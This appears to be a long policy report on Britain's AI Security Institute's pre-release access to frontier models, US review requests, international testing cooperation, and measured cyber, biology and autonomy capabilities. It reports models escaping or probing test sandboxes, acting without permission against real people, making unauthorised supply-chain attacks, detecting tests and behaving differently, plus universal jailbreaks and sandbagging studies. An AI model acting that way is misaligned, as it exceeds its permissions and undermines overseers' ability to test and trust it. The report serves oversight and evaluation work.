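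There is fairly good evidence that the White House made the request. Politico cited both the official and another person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. There is less evidence about when the White House first made the request. If it did so only in September, the request can't explain why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. The official's reference to "every new frontier model" suggests that the policy was older.

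The security argument has some force. Whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has a head start, which the American government can use to repair its own systems. Sharing the model with AISI also adds another place where someone might steal access. But Britain has systems to protect as well. Narayan said in October that frontier AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A 30-day wait for a new model would be almost four times as long as that.

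Waiting would also leave AISI less time to test. If a developer had a model ready 35 days before a public launch and American agencies used the full 30 days, AISI would have five. METR needed three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, and MPs had already questioned the compressed testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A request that the United States test first could therefore prevent useful British testing before release, even if the US government never intended to exclude AISI. A developer could avoid this by postponing its launch, though the delay would put it at some disadvantage.

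The request was awkward for Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, who had met Trump in New York on 22 September. Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Business Standard reported that Trump quickly dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### What did Britain secure in October?

On 12 October, Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies for several weeks to "retain" AISI's access before release. The talks included a meeting of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, and discussions at the United Nations. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*,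 a Bloomberg article, said that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited The Telegraph with reporting it first.

Some headlines made this sound more complete than Narayan did. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called it the reversal of a "ban", although Politico had reported a request to wait for an American review. Narayan did not say whether that review would still come first. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

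The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The word "retain" fits that position. Because the government had never admitted a general loss, it could announce that access would continue without explaining which models AISI had missed or what it had promised Washington.

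### Who tested the later models?

The November releases are better evidence than the speech. AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI also had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra when OpenAI released it the same month. So both companies named in the September request were again sharing important new models with AISI.

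| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | It had a version by the release date |

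The entry for 22 September is the least certain. It comes from an ITPro article based on Politico's reporting, and neither company responded to ITPro before publication. The British government does not routinely say which models AISI tests, so outsiders have to rely on developers' documents and leaks.

CAISI and the NSA are not among the testers named for Mythos 5.2, or among those named in the Mythos 5.1 card's account of safeguard testing. American agencies may still have tested the models, because a review under the executive order may be classified and the developer may have agreed not to discuss it. The lists also reveal little about what each tester received. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

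### Which explanation fits best?

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI within days of OpenAI sharing GPT-6 Astra with the institute. Any explanation of Anthropic's decision also has to account for OpenAI's.

The most direct evidence is of American pressure. A US official described a policy of reviewing models before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners. Anthropic would not have needed to coordinate if it had been free to choose its partners.

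Astra counts against this explanation only if the White House wanted to exclude AISI altogether. If it only wanted American agencies to test first, they may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before the launch, but not with Mythos 5.1. They may also have finished early enough with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which AISI tested in time for their launch in June. The dates of the American reviews would show whether this happened, but they are not public.

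The difference may also come from the companies' relations with Washington. Anthropic had been subject to the export controls in June, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra came out, according to Semafor. The White House had also accused Anthropic of giving access to the wrong foreign organisation. OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when asked and had faced no comparable order. The same informal policy could therefore have made Anthropic much more cautious than OpenAI, in which case the company would have chosen its own strategy, but partly out of fear of the government.

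It is harder to think of a purely commercial reason for keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Anthropic had praised AISI's work in 2025 and redesigned a safeguard because of the two institutes' findings. Withholding the model saved some staff time, but it caused bad publicity and gave up free help from a tester that knew the company's systems. Anthropic also shared Mythos 5.2 with AISI two months later, which we would not expect if it had decided that it no longer needed AISI.

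Security concerns explain more of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI than they first appear to. The models' capabilities alone don't account for it, because AISI received Astra despite its "Critical" rating. But Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to worry about what happened during the tests. Of the 19 unsanctioned events in AISI's July exercise, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations.

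The return of access in November also fits this explanation. AISI had announced changes to its security in October, and the new model was much less likely to escape from a test. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. The figure was 39% for Mythos 5, which AISI had received before the July exercise revealed the problem.

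The security explanation has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic still let outsiders test Mythos 5.1, and one of them saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Second, and more importantly, a concern about AISI's test environment would not explain why every other organisation outside the United States also went without the model. Security may have added to Anthropic's caution, but the limit to American organisations looks more like government policy.

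British regulation is the weakest explanation. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, wrote on X that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", according to TNW. Narayan had also declined in August to rule out a law on testing before release, eWeek reported, and a developer might have wanted to show its displeasure. But OpenAI faced the same laws and the same possible legislation, and still shared Astra. The accounts of the October announcement also mention no change in British regulation.

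The most likely explanation is therefore that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 because the US government wanted to review it first, or because Anthropic feared offending the US government. Doubts about running Anthropic's models safely may have made the decision easier. This judgement could change if Anthropic published its reasons or either government published the dates of the American review.

### Can access that depends on Washington last?

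Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, expected more restrictions. He called the Mythos 5.1 episode "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". According to TNW's account of his argument, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

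The executive order supports part of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer for members of Congress, finds that Trump's order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Governments don't usually let other countries decide freely about such assets. But AISI's return to testing in October and November counts against the idea that its access is already disappearing. McBride's two years have barely begun, so these few months can't settle the question.

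Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than about Britain's position. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. On this view, keeping AISI away from a model also hurts the United States, because the better-staffed institute may find flaws that American testers miss. This gives Washington a reason to let the British tests continue, though that reason would be weaker if CAISI grew or if the NSA's classified testing made AISI's cyber work redundant.

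Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and the rights of creative workers, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent safety testing compulsory. This would help if a developer didn't want to cooperate, but much less if the US government had forbidden it to share the model. A British law can't cancel an American export order, so the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. Most developers would lose less by keeping it out, which would leave British users, as well as testers, without the model.

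Other ways to make access more secure also have limits. Britain could ask Washington for a written commitment that gives AISI a fixed place in the order of testing and a minimum number of days before launch. No such document is public, and a US administration could probably withdraw an informal promise as quickly as it made one. Britain could also rely less on American developers. Ministers told the House of Lords in June that they were investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, including £500 million that would go directly to British AI firms. Even if this produced a strong British model, AISI would still need permission to test the American models that British people and companies use.

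The two governments may also have new disagreements. Burnham wants a single set of global principles for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, while Trump has said that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Washington could start using AISI's access as a bargaining chip, although there is no evidence that it has done so.

In July, before the September reports, Narayan called AISI's access "very tenuous". When Bloomberg asked him in October how long the new arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident that AISI would be able to test "the latest generation of models", but did not promise that it could test the next one.

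## Can one country's tests serve other countries?

One country's tests can inform other governments and spare a developer some repeated work, but no government is known to have formally accepted another's results in place of its own. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models together, and several other governments exchange methods and some findings. Many governments still want their own access to models, partly because the most useful results are often secret and partly to avoid depending on the United States or Britain.

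Governments originally expected to do much more of the testing themselves. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, developers backed a testing plan that involved agencies in ten countries and the EU, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Eleven separate tests of every model would take a lot of a developer's time, and each extra tester would probably find less that was new.

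### Three ways to share the work

In a joint evaluation, two or more institutes test the same version of a model. They agree with the developer on access, divide the tests or each run the same ones, compare their findings and write a single report. The developer prepares one set of special configurations and receives one set of findings, though it must still answer questions from more than one team. Each government's own staff have used the model, so it takes fairly little on trust, but it relies on its partner for tests that only the partner ran.

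Alternatively, one institute can test a model alone and send other governments a report of the findings its agreement with the developer allows it to share, ideally with the prompts, settings and records of what the model did. The recipients have to trust that the institute tested competently and left out nothing important, and that the developer later released much the same model.

A further step would be formal acceptance, in which two governments agree in advance which tests count and what result is good enough. One would then test the model, and the other would treat the result as if its own institute had produced it. The second government would have to trust the first one's methods, its judgement of how much risk is acceptable, and its willingness to report bad news about its own country's companies.

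An invented example shows how much of a developer's staff time each arrangement could save. Five governments want to test a model, and each full test takes 60 days of that time. Five separate tests take 300 days. A joint test might take 100 days, if each institute after the first adds ten days of questions. If one government tests alone and shares its results, the total is 60 days, but it rises to 180 if two of the other governments read the report and still want their own tests. Formal acceptance would keep the total at 60 days, because the other four governments would have agreed not to repeat the test.

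### What Britain and the United States do together

Joint testing of unreleased models has happened, but publicly only between these two countries. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

More recently, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack that AISI had used on Mythos Preview, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

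The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on real flaws in software that Google's Chrome browser uses. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

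Another government could learn a lot from this assessment. The institutes disclosed how many attempts they made and how much computing power they allowed, and warned that the simulated network had no active defenders. They also explained that they could run only some of the tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

Once a model's weights are public, other governments can also repeat the tests themselves. They could not easily repeat the comparison with closed American models, because the institutes tested versions with some safeguards switched off, and few governments can get those versions. Shared results are therefore easiest to check for open-weight models, but other governments need them least for these models because they can run the tests themselves.

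### What does the international network do?

In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which fits its present focus on the science of measurement rather than on deciding which models are safe. It still has its ten original members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

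The network's members have also tested models together. In an exercise that AISI reported in July 2025, they studied how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. They aimed to improve test methods. There is no public sign that this or any other network exercise used an unreleased model.

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said the country would use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The whole network, rather than Britain alone, published the guidance in July as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

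The NAAIMES guidance helps explain why two competent institutes can get different scores. Institutes should grade answers by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model can do. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators who adjust a test while running it to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A foreign government could use those records to judge whether the test was fair.

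However, the guidance leaves out much of what AISI and CAISI do with unreleased models. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task. It leaves tests of AI agents, such as those on cyber ranges, to other publications. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to release. The members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

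### Why governments still want their own access

Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle to sharing. AISI reports that Canada's institute has argued for as much transparency as possible, but would still withhold sensitive test data on weapons and hacking, and details of jailbreaks. This is sensible, because an attacker could use the material and a developer could train a model on the test questions. But another government would need much of this material to check the result. American tests may also be classified, and CEPA observes that governments don't want to depend on classified US assessments any more than on the companies' own claims.

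A model may also behave differently in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports emerging evidence that safety performance can get worse outside English. It is unclear whether the model gets worse or the filters around it miss more, so testers need to examine the model and the finished product separately. If AISI failed to break a safeguard in English, South Korea could not assume that the safeguard would hold in Korean.

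Local infrastructure creates a similar problem. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the applications built on models as well as the models. A hospital's AI assistant might have access to patient records and software that no foreign institute has seen. A foreign test could still show the hospital that the underlying model is easy to hijack, which would help it decide what to test first.

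A government is also responsible to its own courts and voters. If it relied on a foreign test of a model that later caused serious harm, the foreign institute would probably not have to compensate anyone. France's institute advises evaluators to first ask what decision a test will inform and for whom. A test that AISI designed to help British officials protect British networks might not give a French regulator the information it needs.

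Some governments may also doubt a foreign tester's independence. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. That is normal for a government agency, but it gives other countries a reason to be cautious about CAISI's findings on American companies or their foreign rivals. AISI needs the goodwill of the developers it tests, which is a different weakness, though its record of reporting flaws in every leading model should reassure other governments somewhat.

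Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. But CEPA reports that he can imagine governments sharing warnings, even with China, about catastrophic risks such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A warning requires less trust than formal acceptance of another country's tests, because a government can take precautions without agreeing to treat every model that passes those tests as safe.

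### Britain and the "middle powers"

The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made other countries more worried about relying on American decisions. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe described "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the administration cut off access to Fable.

The US restrictions on Mythos also unsettled AI safety institutes, according to Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute. He said delegates at the July meeting in Seoul wanted earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). He also described growing concern that American and Chinese controls on frontier AI could put other countries at a strategic disadvantage. This is one official's account, but it suggests that some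 institutes want notice of American decisions as well as test results.

Britain has tried to use AISI's experience to build partnerships with such countries. Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that Britain would work with, and said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos Preview. She insisted this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June.

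Britain's renewed partnership with Canada, from October 2026, is more detailed. The two countries will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. They also plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This comes closer to formal acceptance than any of the other agreements, but the recognition applies to security practices, not to the results of tests on particular models.

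Britain can share findings only about models it has been able to test. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, Britain's partners also lost the chance of an early British assessment. Countries that rely on AISI still depend on Washington, because an American review that comes first delays AISI's results.

### Do the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact create a right of access?

Some governments want an international body to help check models. In September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, suggested exploring an institution that could set standards and "enable verification" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Such a body might ease doubts about any one country's independence, but it would need access to American and Chinese models.

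The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with executives from ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Burnham joined the meeting remotely and the US Treasury secretary took part, but neither Britain nor the United States was among the first signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early supporter, although Japan is not on the list Canada released.

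Developers that signed the Call promise to help qualified independent experts evaluate their advanced models, according to the French government communiqué summarised in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to create a common evaluation framework, drawing on NAAIMES's work, and to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. Governments could then compare those results from several testers without negotiating with each one.

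None of this gives a government the right to test a model. The Call is non-binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the communiqué sets out no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says the companies committed to permit "some independent testing", so a developer could probably keep its promise by hiring a private testing firm. The reported commitments also do not require governments to accept each other's results. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways.

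Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree to it at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the agreement, including that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". Experts could do this by reviewing a company's procedures, without using an unreleased model. The government has not specified who would choose the experts or whether the checks would happen before release.

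Burnham had seemed to want more in September, when he told the UN that global standards should secure the transparency and access needed to improve preparedness, according to Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas*. The four guardrails do not mention access. AISI may fill some of the gaps when it publishes proposed international standards, which the government has promised before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries, but AISI would probably still need developers' permission to share confidential findings.

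A G20 compact could bring in the United States and China, which are both members but did not sign the Paris Call. Burnham would first have to persuade Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

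## What does early access show about AI capabilities and risks?

Early access has let governments test models without their safeguards, including some models that the public could not use at all. AISI's results show rapid progress in every dangerous ability it tracks. In April 2026 one model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and by November two could reliably take over a hardened one. But AISI could have traced most of the long-term trend without early access, by testing models after release, if developers had still supplied versions without safeguards.

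### What does a tester gain by being early?

Once a model is on sale, a tester with an ordinary account can learn a lot about it by asking it exam questions, setting it hacking tasks and attacking its safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. If a model is open-weight, a tester can also cheaply undo its refusal training.

Governments gain some things from seeing a model early, and others from the developer's cooperation, which can continue after release.

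| What the tester gets | Could it get this after release? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | No | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra the week before its launch |
| A version without safeguards | Yes, if the developer agrees | OpenAI's models on Zero Energy |
| Technical help | Yes, if the developer agrees | CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent |
| A model that may never go on general sale | No | Claude Mythos Preview |

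Without access to a version that has no safeguards, testers have to jailbreak a model before they can measure its dangerous knowledge. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says the forbidden information its jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. But AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to jailbreak one well-defended model, and a version without safeguards saves this work.

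Technical help from the developer is useful at any stage, as it was in CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent after its release. Even with this help, AISI often cannot train a model further on chosen data, which might bring out more of its abilities. AISI may therefore underestimate what the model could do for a determined attacker.

Early access matters most when the developer does not release the model to the public, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In that case, it let AISI publish an outside measurement of the model's hacking skill. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. AISI used its own simulated networks, so its tests did not check this claim.

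### How do testers build a trend?

Testers measure progress by giving successive models the same tasks under the same limits and recording how often each model succeeds. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute does this for hacking. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a fixed set. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

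AISI then looks at how a model does on tasks that take an expert different lengths of time, and estimates the length at which it would complete 80% of similar tasks. This length is the model's time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. A horizon that starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

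The February estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI had few models to work with, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could tell both were ahead of the trend, but not by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Testers have to replace tasks that become this easy, which breaks the trend line, but they can partly repair it by running older models on the new test.

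### Why budgets change the result

AISI limits each attempt in its fixed set to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers set such limits to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI explained in a study with Irregular that these limits used to make little difference, because older models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens rarely helped.

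AISI tested models on seven benchmarks and found that more computing raised success rates by up to 25%, with newer models gaining the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A fixed computing limit therefore lowers newer models' scores more than older models'. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

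Suppose an old model solves 20% of tasks on a small token budget and 22% on a large one, while a new model solves 40% and 60%. The improvement is 20 percentage points on the small budget and 38 on the large one. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can afford the tokens.

The software that connects a model to its tools, called a scaffold, also affects test results. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to solve a quarter of the tasks. If a tester improves the scaffold between tests of two models without saying so, some of the apparent progress between the models will be due to the scaffold.

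### What did the Frontier AI Trends Report find?

The latest edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, with each task usually run ten times per model. AISI had access to some models before release or with different safeguards from the public version, but the report does not label individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which results depended on early access. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version than the one first released, so those results did not depend on early access.

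| Ability | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Length of hacking task solved half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts' score (2022) | Up to 60% above experts' score |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
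| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |

In 2025, AISI first tested a model that could complete an expert-level cyber task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. Models were much worse at long attacks. On one simulated network, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two, though this finding was out of date within four months.

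The biology and chemistry percentages are relative to experts' scores. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. When AISI asked for help with laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, scoring a little over 80%. Models had also passed experts in chemistry, though by less than in biology.

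Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, so AISI also studied whether models help people without a scientific background write instructions for a virology experiment. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with those who had only the internet. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, 54% of the other group would have.

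AISI reported that beginners could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence that the model helped, because the heaviest users may have been more persistent. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. These results suggest that some of the barriers to making a weapon are lower than they were, but none of them shows that a beginner could make one with a model's help.

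AISI tested autonomy with 11 tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves to other machines and staying there. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

AISI also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An automated search of more than 2,700 test records found no model reasoning about doing this, though a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. Models can sandbag when told to, so undetected sandbagging is possible.

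The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* emphasised that early signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments. In July 2026, however, agents in an AI Security Institute (AISI) test acted without permission against real people and organisations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

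The report's findings on safeguards are mixed. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. This took ten minutes for one model, using a publicly known weakness, but a model released six months later required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to bypass. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so a government can't infer from a model's abilities how well its safeguards will work and has to test both.

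### Mythos Preview: three successes in ten attempts

The April 2026 results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) went well beyond those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

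Each attempt on The Last Ones had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit that AISI uses for its time horizons. The model was still making progress near that limit, so it might have done better with more tokens. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

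Three successes in ten attempts is an observed rate of 30%, but the model's true success rate could be quite different. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which has these limits:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.3), *n* is the number of attempts (10), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is centered on 0.356 and extends 0.248 in each direction, so it runs from about 11% to 60%. The calculation assumes the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to 22% to 40%, but the test would cost ten times as much.

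The same calculation for other models on this range shows how hard it is to rank them by completed attacks alone.

| Model | Attacks completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial system, in three of ten attempts. The first version had never completed it, which is further evidence that the later one was better. AISI concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable between checkpoints, without a new release. Someone who tests only public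 releases would miss such changes or discover them later.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by AISI staff, describes pass rates of this kind as the main statistics in the institute's pre-deployment tests. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 69%. Ten attempts were therefore too few to measure the model's reliability, but enough to show that an attacker who kept trying could expect to get in eventually, at least on a network where nobody responds to the failures.

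GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result within weeks. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also thinks that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer could produce a dangerous hacking model without trying to, and governments would need to test general-purpose models for hacking even when developers advertise them for something else.

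### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was becoming too easy, so AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range. AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve the new range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

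| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6 Astra had about as many runs as Mythos Preview, but perfect scores leave less uncertainty. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%.

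The two Astra models, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks apart, had similar success rates, but GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time than its predecessor and cost 61% less. Success rates alone don't capture this improvement, which matters because an attacker with a fixed budget can try more attacks when each one costs less.

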